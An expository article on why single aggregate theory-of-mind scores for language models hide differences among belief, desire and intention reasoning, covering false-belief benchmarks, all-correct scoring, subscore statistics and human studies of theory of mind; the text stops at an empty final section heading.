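# Aggregate Theory of Mind Scores: What One Number Hides About Belief, Desire and Intention Reasoning

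## Theory of mind and how language models are tested for it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. People rely on it when they guess why a friend has gone quiet, or where a colleague will look for a file that somebody else has moved. Researchers now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the same ability. They often combine the results on different kinds of question into one aggregate score, usually an average accuracy.

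Theory of mind has parts, and a very short story can distinguish some of them. Mara wants tea and last saw it in the blue tin. While she is out, Jon moves it to the red tin.

Suppose Mara wants tea, which she left in a blue tin, but someone moved it while she was out. Asking where she thinks the tea is tests belief attribution, which means working out what someone takes to be true, including when it is false. Asking what she wants to drink tests desire reasoning, which means working out what someone wants or prefers, including when it differs from one's own preference. A reader who dislikes tea must still answer "tea". If Mara comes home and opens the blue tin, asking what she is trying to do tests intention inference, which means working out what someone is trying to do, or meant to do, by an action or remark. Because the tin is empty, a reader can make sense of her action only by combining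 her desire for tea with her false belief about where it is. A control question, such as where the tea is now, checks comprehension of the story's facts, not mental-state reasoning.

| Question | Answer | What settles it | A change to the story that alters the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: where does Mara think the tea is? | The blue tin | What she saw and what she missed | She watches Jon through the window |
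| Desire: what does she want to drink? | Tea | Her preference | She wants coffee today |
| Intention: she opens the blue tin; what is she trying to do? | Get the tea | Her action, her wish and her belief together | She saw Jon empty the tin and has biscuits to put away |
| Control: where is the tea now? | The red tin | What Jon did | Jon puts the tea in a drawer |

The separation is not perfect, because if Mara watches Jon through the window, her belief changes, and so does the likely meaning of anything she then does with the blue tin. The desire question is also very easy, because the story states her wish. A harder item would require the reader to infer it from her choices. These few lines also don't show whether Jon meant to hide the tea from her.

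### The false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from work on a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) called a system of inferences about mental states a theory because nobody can observe those states directly, and because the inferences allow predictions about what others will do. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. After each tape, they offered her two photographs, one showing a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem.

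Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that Sarah attributed to the actor both a purpose and knowledge of how to achieve it. But she might have understood only that he wanted the bananas, and then chosen what she would have done herself, which they described as "a theory of mind restricted to purpose". She might also have been completing a familiar sequence by association. The paper that introduced the term "theory of mind" therefore already included the idea that someone could infer desires without inferring beliefs.

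A clean test of reasoning about belief needs a case where the belief is false. If Mara had watched Jon move the tea, anyone who knew where it was could answer for her without thinking about her. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised such a case in 1983. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) retells a version in which a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, his mother moves it to a green one while he is out, and children are asked where he will look for it. The original abstract is reproduced in the *Theory of Mind* entry of PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations. None of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

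Wimmer and Perner also asked the children where the object had started, an early form of control question. Four-to-six-year-olds had forgotten in only about 20% of the cases where they went wrong, so poor memory could not explain most of the errors. Later in the stories, the protagonist wanted either to mislead a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. Mara, for example, would try to keep the tea from a greedy flatmate by sending him to the red tin, not knowing that the tea is there. Children who had answered the belief question correctly also correctly judged where the protagonist would send the other person 85% of the time, whatever their age.

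Another standard version, the unexpected-contents task, uses a misleading container in place of a secret move. An experimenter shows a child that a crayon box contains sweets, then asks what someone who has not looked inside will think it holds.

Psychologists test children for much more than false beliefs. In 2020 a review of tests for children up to the age of five produced a classification called Abilities in Theory of Mind Space, or ATOMS. Its seven categories, as Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe them, are:

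- emotions
- desires
- intentions
- percepts, meaning what someone can see or hear
- knowledge, including how it depends on what someone has had a chance to perceive
- beliefs
- non-literal communication, such as irony, white lies and faux pas (social gaffes)

Researchers who study language models have adopted ATOMS as a checklist, but they cover its seven categories unevenly. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in their survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, that beliefs are studied the most.

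### From a story to a score

A text benchmark is a fixed collection of such stories with questions and an answer key. Its builders write the stories by hand, fill in templates, or have a language model generate them. In the multiple-choice format, each question comes with options, here "blue tin" and "red tin". The tester gives the model the story, question and options, then checks the model's choice against the key. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. With two tins to choose from, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

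ToMi, a widely used benchmark from 2019, builds its stories from templates with random distractors. Each story comes with questions about reality (where is the object now?), memory (where was it at the start?) and beliefs. Belief questions can be first-order (where will Mara look?) or second-order (where does Jon think Mara will look?). ToMi also includes true-belief questions, in which the character's belief is accurate, because a model that always named the old location would otherwise score very well.

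The ToMi paper also proposes a stricter measure called story accuracy, which credits a story only when the model answers every question about it correctly. A model that gets three of the four questions about Mara right scores 75% when each question is counted separately, but 0% for story accuracy.

Later benchmarks are broader. According to van Duijn and colleagues, ToMBench has 2,860 items in English and Chinese covering 8 tasks and 31 social-cognitive abilities, all written from scratch to keep the answers out of models' training data. Every item is multiple-choice, which removes subjective judgement from the marking, but Chen and colleagues point out that the chosen option alone cannot show whether the model understood the question.

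### The dispute over false-belief results

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, handled false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-olds. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for the version he published in 2024, so that models could not simply recall the answers. Kosinski compared the results of eleven models with earlier results from children. The newer GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

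Kosinski argued that either the standard tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink the tests. He accepted the tests. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, object to equating passing the task with attributing false beliefs, and attributing false beliefs with having theory of mind. Even if the first equation holds, the second is a large step, since correctly predicting where someone with a false belief will look is no evidence about desires, irony or embarrassment. When *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people on a battery of separate tests, GPT-4 models matched or beat people on false beliefs but struggled to detect faux pas. Follow-up tests traced that weakness to excessive caution about committing to a conclusion,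 not to a failure of inference.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, challenged the earlier results within weeks by changing a detail or two in Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 had correctly given "chocolate" a 99% probability as the end of the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". It still gave "chocolate" 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the false label herself.

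In another story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. Ullman asked GPT-3.5 where Mark would think the cat was, and it assigned a 99% probability to the basket.

GPT-3.5 did succeed on one transparent-bag prompt, favouring "popcorn" as the end of a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. An earlier draft had listed this as a failure too, but Ullman found that an accidental double space in the prompt had changed the answer to "chocolate".

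Ullman thought that a few failures should count against many passes. For example, a machine that solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261 scores 99%, yet it has not learned a general method of multiplication. Shapira and colleagues tested language models on a wider set of tasks and found similar failures on adversarial examples, which are designed to defeat shortcuts. They suspected that the models' successes came from shallow rules of thumb.

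However, the failures do not always show which ability failed. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container stories step by step and concluded that models often lack the common-sense knowledge that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model with that gap will misjudge Sam's belief even if its belief attribution is otherwise sound. This plausibly explains errors about the clear plastic bag, but it is a much weaker explanation for errors on the question about Mark, who knew where he had put the cat without having to see into any container.

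Hu and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind: giving the answers people give, or reaching them by the kind of computation people use. Most of the favourable evidence concerns the answers, while critics alter the stories to probe the computation, so both camps can be right. The underlying issue is construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is named after. Replying to Kosinski in the letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledged his control trials but asked for tests of further explanations, including associative learning, which Premack and Woodruff had also faced as a rival explanation with Sarah.

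### Newer reasoning models

Reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, handle altered stories much better than GPT-3.5 did. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on the principles behind Ullman's changes, because Ullman's own stories might be in newer models' training data. Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini solved most of the new stories.

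Every model still failed the moved-object story when the containers were transparent or when the object was placed on a container instead of in it. On the ten items without these changes, Claude scored ten out of ten with reasoning on and seven with it off. The seven is a little generous because the scoring gave partial credit to a model that corrected itself when asked for its reasons. Without reasoning, Claude answered that a man who had put toys in a shoe box and labelled it himself would believe it held shoes, then reversed its answer when asked "Why?".

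In one of the unsolved stories, someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, where anyone entering the room would see it. Claude classed this as a classic false-belief task and answered that the flower's owner would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such stories are trivial only for a reader who can picture the room. However, matching the story to a familiar type would produce the same error, and the expected answer also assumes that the owner looks around before searching. The models tested date from 2025, and later ones may well pass. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding an answer they could often reach already, but does not give them a fundamentally new form of theory of mind.

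More reasoning does not always improve accuracy. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 comparison by Gong and colleagues on three benchmarks, in which accuracy tended to fall as the written reasoning grew longer. This is compatible with the Claude result, since a moderate amount of reasoning may help even if a great deal hurts. In their textbook, Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that current frontier models perform about as well as people across different tests when judged by their observable answers, but attribute apparent successes largely to leaked test material and brittle formats.

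In benchmark figures that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from an earlier study, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high-effort setting correctly answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions on a reworded version of ToMi, but only 28.5% of the true-belief ones. A model with that record may well predict that Mara will look in the blue tin even when she has watched Jon move the tea. o3-mini's average was 64%. A reader given only that number, labelled "theory of mind", could not tell that the model did well on one kind of question and badly on the other.

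## What an average score leaves out

### Three models with the same average

Suppose a benchmark gives three hypothetical models separate scores for belief attribution, desire reasoning and intention inference. Each scored ability is an axis, and a model's scores on all the axes make up its profile.

| Model | Belief | Desire | Intention | Plain average | Average over 600 belief, 200 desire and 200 intention items | Average over 200 belief, 200 desire and 600 intention items |
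|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 85 | 60 | 80 | 86 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 85 | 95 | 80 | 72 | 86 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Models A and B both have a plain average of 80, which gives no reason to prefer either. But A is the better choice for noticing that Mara didn't see the tea being moved, and B is better for working out what she wants when she opens the blue tin.

The plain average weights the axes equally. If a benchmark counts every question equally, an axis with more questions gets more weight. With 600 belief, 200 desire and 200 intention questions, A scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 86, while B scores 72. Swapping the belief and intention counts reverses the order, although neither model has changed. Since researchers study beliefs the most, a test that pools existing questions will probably favour a model like A.

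An average limits how low the score on any one axis can be. A model that averages 80 across three axes must score at least 40 on each, because two scores of 100 and one of 40 average 80. In general, the weakest of k axes scores at least 100 − k × (100 − average). An average of 95 therefore guarantees at least 85 on each of three axes, but only 70 on each of six.

### Requiring every answer to be right

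Suppose that each story has one question per axis, and that a model passes a story only if it answers all three correctly. The ToMi paper proposed this measure, story accuracy. Over 100 stories, models A, B and C each give 60 wrong answers. If a model's wrong answers all fall in different stories, it fails 60 stories and passes 40.

If errors on the three axes are independent, A and B pass about 48 stories and C about 51. C could pass as many as 80 if its errors coincide, with three wrong answers in each of 20 stories. A cannot pass more than 60, because it gets the intention question wrong in 40 stories, and B has the same limit because of its belief errors.

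The average score determines the fewest stories a model could have passed, and the score on its weakest axis determines the most. The actual number depends on whether the model's errors occur in the same stories, which even the full profile does not show.

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) applied all-correct scoring to questions about a single ability. Its stories are conversations in which someone leaves, the others exchange information, and that person returns. For each piece of information, *FANToM* asks what a participant believes about it, who could answer a question about it, and who has access to it. Each question has two answer formats, which makes six question types. In *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?* (2023), Kim explains that all six depend on working out who is aware of the information.

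Models did much better at choosing between offered beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something, even though choosing the right belief depends on knowing who knew what, which is what the lists ask for. When Kim and colleagues gave credit only if a model answered every type of question correctly, scores dropped sharply, and they concluded that some of the apparent successes were illusory. GPT-4 had the best score on this stricter measure in 2023, at 12.3%.

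In 2026 Lukas Frei reran the test on newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% and three other leading models scored above 60%, while people scored 87.5% in the original study. Frei used 174 of the 870 question sets and graded answers with a language model instead of the original automatic marking rules, so the rise in scores since 2023 reflects both better answers and different marking.

The comparison with people has the same weakness, though sampling error on 174 sets is only about 3.6 points, far too small to explain a 20-point gap. A few answers in the answer key are also debatable. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition while Elena is present and later greets a newcomer, Nina, as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina does not know the tradition, but a model answered that he believes she does. Frei has suggested that such benchmarks also evaluate the reasoning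 behind an answer.

All-correct scoring magnifies occasional errors. A model that answers each of a set's six questions correctly 95% of the time passes only 74% of sets if its errors are independent. The result is also still one number, so readers cannot tell which questions the model missed.

### A lead that depends on the questions included

A comparison of real models in *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of questions and weights can matter. The paper tested Jev, four other typed decision models and seven generative language models on 11,117 questions from nine existing benchmarks. Typed decision models receive a situation, a question and a list of options, and return a choice with a probability for each option instead of free text.

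They adapted the ATOMS categories to sort questions into six groups: knowledge access; beliefs; goals, desires and intentions; emotions; social pragmatics, which covers non-literal and socially situated meaning; and mental-state application, which means using a mental state to predict or judge behaviour. They calculated accuracy in three steps:

- **Benchmark accuracy** = 100 × correct answers ÷ number of questions in that benchmark
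- **Overall accuracy** = the sum of the nine benchmark accuracies ÷ 9
- **Accuracy on an ability** = the average, over the benchmarks with questions on that ability, of 100 × correct answers on those questions ÷ number of those questions

Averaging over benchmarks stops the largest ones from dominating, but it gives each question in a small benchmark more weight. OpenToM contributes 2,533 questions and ToMi only 254, so each ToMi question counts about ten times as much towards the overall score as an OpenToM question.

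Jev came first overall with 73.2%, ahead of GPT-3.5 with 71.6%. Both scores include the benchmarks' own control questions. When Chung and colleagues removed all 920 of them, GPT-3.5 led with 70.9% to Jev's 69.1%. They estimated the difference at 1.79 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 3.48, which barely excludes zero.

ToMi explains most of the reversal. Jev did better on its 158 control questions (81.6% against 65.8%) and far worse on its 96 belief questions (50.0% against 83.3%). The two models were nearly level on ToMi when both kinds were counted, but Jev trailed by 33 points once the controls were removed. Because ToMi makes up a ninth of the overall score, this moved the comparison by about 3.4 points, which is as large as the whole reversal because the changes on other benchmarks roughly cancel out.

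The lead therefore depends on 96 of the 10,197 remaining questions. If all 10,197 counted equally, Jev would still be ahead by about a point and a half, as calculated from the published scores.

Jev beats GPT-3.5 on every ability score except knowledge access, five of the six in all. These scores also exclude control questions. GPT-3.5 can still lead the overall average because ToMi counts for a ninth of that average, but affects the ability scores only as one of eight benchmarks with belief questions.

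Even a score for one ability can average very different results. Jev scored higher than GPT-3.5 on FANToM's belief questions (73.1% versus 35.2%) but lower on ToMi. Chung and colleagues also group desires and intentions together, so their ability scores cannot show whether a model is good at one and poor at the other.

### Recording what a score covers

Even a perfectly weighted average can mislead readers who take its label too broadly. In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks named after a social ability often test only part of it, while readers treat a high score as evidence of the whole ability. For example, false-belief tests cover reasoning about what people think, but not the understanding of emotions that many psychologists also include in theory of mind.

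Empathy illustrates the problem because it can involve a motivation to help someone or merely one's own anxiety at their distress. A chatbot that responds with steady compassion and one that mirrors a user's distress could receive the same empathy score, although the mirroring could do harm. This example is a diagram, not a measurement of two real chatbots, so it shows that different profiles can produce the same score but not how often this happens.

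Their proposed remedy is a short document to accompany each evaluation, the Theory Trace Card. It has four parts, which a benchmark built from stories like Mara's, with only the belief question, might fill in as follows:

- **Theory:** ATOMS, with its seven categories of mental state.
- **Components exercised:** beliefs only.
- **Task operationalisation:** the model reads a story and chooses one of two tins, and the score is the percentage of correct choices.
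- **Inference and limitations:** a high score supports a claim about attributing beliefs in short written stories, and no claim about desires or intentions.

A card takes little work to add because it requires no change to the questions or the marking. For the same reason, it cannot recover the separate scores behind a published average. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge that different people may fill in the same card differently, and that writing an assumption down does not make it accurate. The card would be most useful alongside separate scores, where readers could use it to see what each score is supposed to measure.

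### The case for a single score

Scores for separate axes are noisier than their average because each is based on fewer answers. If a model gets 80% right on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 points, which is roughly how far the score would typically move if the test used a different 100 items of the same kind. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5.7 points, so a 10-point gap between belief and intention could easily be chance. The average of three such scores has a standard error of only 2.3 points.

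Reducing the error on the difference to 2 points would take about 800 items per axis, but ToMBench has only about 92 for each of its abilities. Questions that share a story increase the error further, because one misreading can produce several wrong answers.

A single score also makes sense if abilities rise and fall together across models. Researchers examine this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All correlations between tests were positive, with a mean of .73, and one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, more than the 40 to 50% typical of human ability tests. They argue that a reliable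 general factor would justify calculating global scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, where one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together the three factors explained 82% of the variation in scores, but they correlated with one another at only .22 to .51.

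Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse on the language-modelling factor, so a change that helps one ability might impair another. Burnell and colleagues caution that their sample was small and the statistical fit was somewhat poor. Their tasks also included direct measures of text prediction, which may partly explain why their results differ from Ilić and Gignac's.

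Progress over time can make a general factor look stronger than it is. Later models do better than early ones on nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate in a sample that mixes them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. When he separated models by period, using four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those from September 2024 onwards.

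The newest group contained only four models, too few for a firm conclusion. If the pattern holds, a single score works better for comparing old models with new ones than for comparing current models with each other, which is what most people choosing a model need to do.

None of the test batteries that Burnell, Ilić and Krakauer and their colleagues analysed includes a dedicated test of theory of mind. In the Jev-ToM results, which cover only twelve models, scores on beliefs correlate with scores on goals, desires and intentions at about .93, calculated from the published averages. Scores on knowledge access and mental-state application correlate at only about .58. The wide range of models, from very small to much stronger ones, inflates both figures, but the .93 still supports using a single score when models differ this much.

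Test scores can be highly correlated across models even when each model does much better on one test than on another. If every model scored 30 points lower on intention than on belief, the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated. Predictions can also be imprecise when the correlation is moderately high. Scores on Ilić and Gignac's tests had a typical standard deviation of 20 points. With a correlation of .73, a prediction of a model's score on one such test from its score on another would typically be off by about 14 points.

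### When a separate score adds information

Exam designers have long faced the same choice between one total and several subscores. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) gives two conditions for reporting a subscore. The subscore must be reliable enough that its users don't mistake noise for real differences, and it must contain information that the rest of the test lacks. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005) proposed guidelines based on the size of prediction errors, which Haberman later developed into a test that combines both conditions.

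A student's observed mathematics subscore on a broader exam includes some luck. Her true subscore is what she would average over many equivalent exams. Haberman asks whether the observed subscore or the observed total score better estimates the true subscore.

The starting point is to guess that every student has the average subscore, and to measure the mean squared error of that guess. Using an observed score to predict the true subscore removes a share of this error equal to the squared correlation between the two. When the predictor is the observed subscore, that share is exactly its reliability, which is the correlation between scores on equivalent versions of the test. A subscore therefore adds value when:

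**reliability of the subscore > (correlation between the true subscore and the observed total)²**

The right-hand side equals the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total, multiplied by the reliability of the total. The total predicts the true subscore better than the observed subscore does if the observed subscore is very noisy, or if students who are good at one subject are almost always good at the others.

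Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, apply the test to an exam for prospective teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects.

| Subject | Reliability of the subscore | Squared correlation of true subscore with observed total | Adds value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | .71 | .72 | No |
| Mathematics | .85 | .76 | Yes |
| Social studies | .67 | .74 | No |
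| Science | .72 | .79 | No |

Sinharay surveyed 25 exams and found that 16 had no subscore that added value. His simulations suggested that to add value, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a correlation with the other subscores below about .85, after correction for measurement error.

Subscores based on only a few questions can be very misleading. Sinharay and colleagues picked out 373 people who had looked strong in science and weak in mathematics on ten questions in each. On another ten questions in each subject, only 49% of them scored higher in science than in mathematics.

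The standard objection to subscores is much weaker for language models than for students, because models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and longer tests are generally more reliable. Under Haberman's rule, if a test has two axes of equal length, spread and reliability, and their true scores correlate at c, each axis adds value when its reliability exceeds 1 + c/2 − 1/(2c). At a correlation of .85, the reliability must exceed about .84. The median reliability of Ilić and Gignac's tests was .97, and at that level a separate axis adds value unless the true correlation is above about .97.

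Reliability depends partly on how much the test-takers differ. At 80% correct on 100 items, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the error variance is 16. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 20, their variance is 400 and the reliability is 1 − 16/400 = .96. Among closely matched models with a standard deviation of 5, the variance is 25 and the reliability is only .36. The same 100 questions could therefore separate strong models from weak ones very well but be of little use for ranking closely matched leaders. With 1,000 questions, the reliability for the closely matched group would rise to about .85.

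Estimating these quantities from a few models adds uncertainty. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's approach uses sample estimates without accounting for sampling variability. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how standard statistical tests can help.

A possible compromise is to report a weighted average of the subscore and the total. One examinee on the teachers' exam scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics but 75 in total, close to the average. The subscore alone gives an estimate of 13.1 for her true mathematics score, the total alone gives 18.3, and the weighted average gives about 14.4. On this exam, weighted averages were more accurate than either score alone in all four subjects. For a model like A, though, averaging would pull the unusually low intention score towards the rest of the profile, making a real weakness look smaller.

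### When a gap is a dissociation

An axis can pass Haberman's test without measuring a distinct ability. It might reliably measure how well models handle long stories or a particular answer format. Psychologists look for stronger evidence of distinct abilities in dissociations, where someone performs well on one ability and poorly on another. Burnell and colleagues note that human cognitive abilities can dissociate even when they usually go together.

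The gap between Model A's scores, 95 on belief and 60 on intention, could reflect a dissociation between the two abilities or just harder intention questions. Those questions might have more options, longer stories or more tempting wrong answers. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about reasoning tasks, which a model may fail because of limits in memory or attention, and calls benchmark scores "descriptive but not diagnostic".

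Raw scores can be misleading when tasks have different chance levels. Jev scored 50.0% on the belief questions of both Hi-ToM and ToMi. That is far above chance on Hi-ToM, which offers fifteen options, so guessing would give less than 7%, but exactly at chance on ToMi, which offers two.

To match tasks for difficulty, a designer can ask about beliefs and intentions in the same stories, with the same number of options, and adjust the questions until a reference group does equally well on both. If most models then scored like C, with 80 on each axis, general difficulty could not explain A's 35-point gap. Scores also need to stay well below the maximum, because a ceiling effect could hide a gap. The choice of reference group matters because questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. For example, Ullman's story about a transparent bag is trivial for people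 but was hard for GPT-3.5.

A double dissociation, where a second model shows the reverse pattern, is stronger evidence. If intention questions were simply harder than belief questions, model B should also score lower on them, but it scores 95 on intention and 60 on belief. No single ranking of the question types by difficulty can explain both models' scores.

Even so, a reversal can have causes other than two separate abilities. SimpleToM, one of the nine benchmarks in Jev-ToM, tests whether a model can tell if a character is aware of something, and whether it can predict or judge behaviour. Jev scored 89.2% on awareness and 44.1% on behaviour, while OpenJev-0.6B, a small typed model, scored 3.7% and 83.5%. Their overall SimpleToM scores were close, at 59.1% and 56.9%, so they look like real versions of A and B.

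OpenJev-0.6B scored 3.7% on the two-option awareness questions, where guessing would get about half right. It scored 6% on another 200 awareness questions that Chung and colleagues drew from SimpleToM, all of which had "no" as the correct answer. A model that habitually answered "yes" would score that low even if it could track what characters know. A test with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers could distinguish that habit from a real weakness.

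## Whether theory of mind is one ability in people

Psychologists have studied theory of mind for more than forty years but still disagree about whether it is one ability or several, as Dowker and Frye (2025) note in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*. If it is one ability, a good score on false-belief stories is evidence that someone also reads desires and intentions well, but if it is several, each has to be tested separately.

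### Why beliefs and desires seem to belong together

The argument that theory of mind is one ability starts from the fact that beliefs and desires explain actions only in combination. For example, Mara opens the blue tin because she wants tea and thinks the tin contains some. Anyone predicting where she will look must therefore take both into account.

*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024) extends the argument to perception and emotion. In a false-belief story, the character's belief comes from what she saw, and her surprise at finding nothing comes from both her belief and her desire. If all these concepts form one network for explaining behaviour, people who do well on one theory-of-mind test should tend to do well on others.

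That prediction does not necessarily follow. Mara's behaviour depends on both her beliefs and her desires, but a reader might be good at tracking what she believes and poor at working out what she wants. That reader would mispredict her behaviour only when her desires were hard to infer.

The prediction is doubtful for adults for another reason. Apperly and Wang, whom Montgomery and colleagues quote, argue that typical adults all have the basic concepts of belief and desire, so those concepts cannot explain why some adults do better than others. Spelling and crosswords both depend on the alphabet, but nearly every literate adult knows it, so it cannot explain why good spellers might also be good at crosswords. Adults' scores on different tests could therefore correlate weakly even if the tests all rely on a single set of concepts. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as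 asynchronous coordination*, complain that research has concentrated on whether people have these concepts and neglected how well they use them.

The case for several abilities starts with the term "theory of mind". In *Deconstructing and reconstructing theory of mind*, Schaafsma, Pfaff and colleagues (2015) argue that researchers use the term vaguely and study theory of mind with very different methods. They propose breaking it down into basic processes, possibly including following eye gaze and tracking intentions, and then rebuilding it from those. Tests could still correlate on this account, because they share some general processes.

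Brain imaging gives the proposal some support. According to *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* (2015), the pattern of brain activity differs between theory-of-mind tasks. But the tasks use different materials, such as written stories and moving shapes, which could produce different activity even if people reasoned about minds the same way in every task.

### Two conditions for a test of theory of mind

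*What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (Quesque and Rossetti, 2020) sets two conditions for a task to count as a test of theory of mind. The task must require participants to represent someone else's mental state, so that they cannot get the right answer through a simpler process, such as recognising a facial expression. That mental state must also differ from the participants' own, so that they cannot succeed by reporting their own.

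The question "Where does Mara think the tea is?" meets both conditions, because the reader knows that the tea has moved. The question "What does Mara want to drink?" meets them less well, because a reader who also wants tea can answer with his own preference, and any reader can copy the word from the story. True-belief questions fail the second condition because the reader and the character believe the same thing.

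Quesque and Rossetti concluded that most of the classic tests do not require participants to represent another person's mental state. Montgomery and colleagues report their verdicts on four common ones:

| Test | What the participant does | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories | Works out what a character wrongly believes | Yes |
| Strange Stories | Explains why a character said something untrue or non-literal, such as a white lie | Yes |
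| Reading the Mind in the Eyes | Chooses one of four words to describe the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes | No |
| Animated triangles | Describes what two moving triangles are doing | No |

These verdicts come from analysing what each task appears to demand, so they need checking against data. The second condition is also rather strict, because someone who correctly notices that a friend shares her opinion has still attributed an opinion to the friend. Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, warn that tasks meeting such conditions might measure only one part of theory of mind, the ability to keep one's own perspective separate from another person's.

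### How well the tests agree

In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, Warnell and Redcay (2019) gave varied sets of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. Scores on the tests barely correlated in any age group. In adults the correlations ranged from −.115 to .125, so a person's score on one test barely predicted their score on another.

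Montgomery and colleagues object that Warnell and Redcay chose their tests for variety rather than to examine a particular theory, and did not measure the adults' language skills or executive function (control skills including holding information in mind and suppressing a first response). Montgomery and colleagues measured both in 207 students with an average age of 19. The students also took the four tests in the table above and answered four questions about how easily they see things from other people's perspectives. The false-belief stories were demanding, with questions such as whether one character thought that another was wrong about what a third wanted.

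The ten correlations ranged from −.03 to .27. The highest was between Strange Stories and false beliefs, and it fell only to .26 when Montgomery and colleagues controlled for vocabulary, executive function and social background. Even this correlation is weak. If scores on both tests follow a normal distribution, a student in the top half on one test has about a 59% chance of being in the top half on the other, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

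A factor analysis grouped Strange Stories, false beliefs and the animated triangles. Montgomery and colleagues call this the "protagonist perspective" factor, because all three tests ask people to explain what characters do in a story. The triangles have no text, but viewers describe them as a story. Nearly a fifth of the students, for example, described one animation as the prank of knocking on a door and running away. The second factor combined high scores on the Eyes test with low scores on the questionnaire, and Montgomery and colleagues could not interpret it.

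The grouping is some evidence against Quesque and Rossetti's classification, which put the triangles in a different category from the two story tests. But it might reflect general skill at following stories. Montgomery and colleagues left out the Strange Stories about physical events and did not analyse the factual questions in the false-belief test, either of which could have helped to test this possibility. They describe the factor as grounds for further research.

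The link between Strange Stories and the Eyes test is the most thoroughly studied. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, pooled 27 samples and found an average correlation of .089, with a 99.9% interval from −.001 to .178. Montgomery and colleagues found a correlation of .08 for the same pair. With a correlation of .089, a person in the top half on one test has about a 53% chance of being in the top half on the other.

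Gernsbacher and Yergeau also list many studies in which other pairs of tests had no significant correlation. That list is weaker evidence than the pooled figure because some of the samples had only about 50 people. At that size, a correlation must reach about .28 to be significant, so these studies would often miss a modest link.

### The overlap with intelligence

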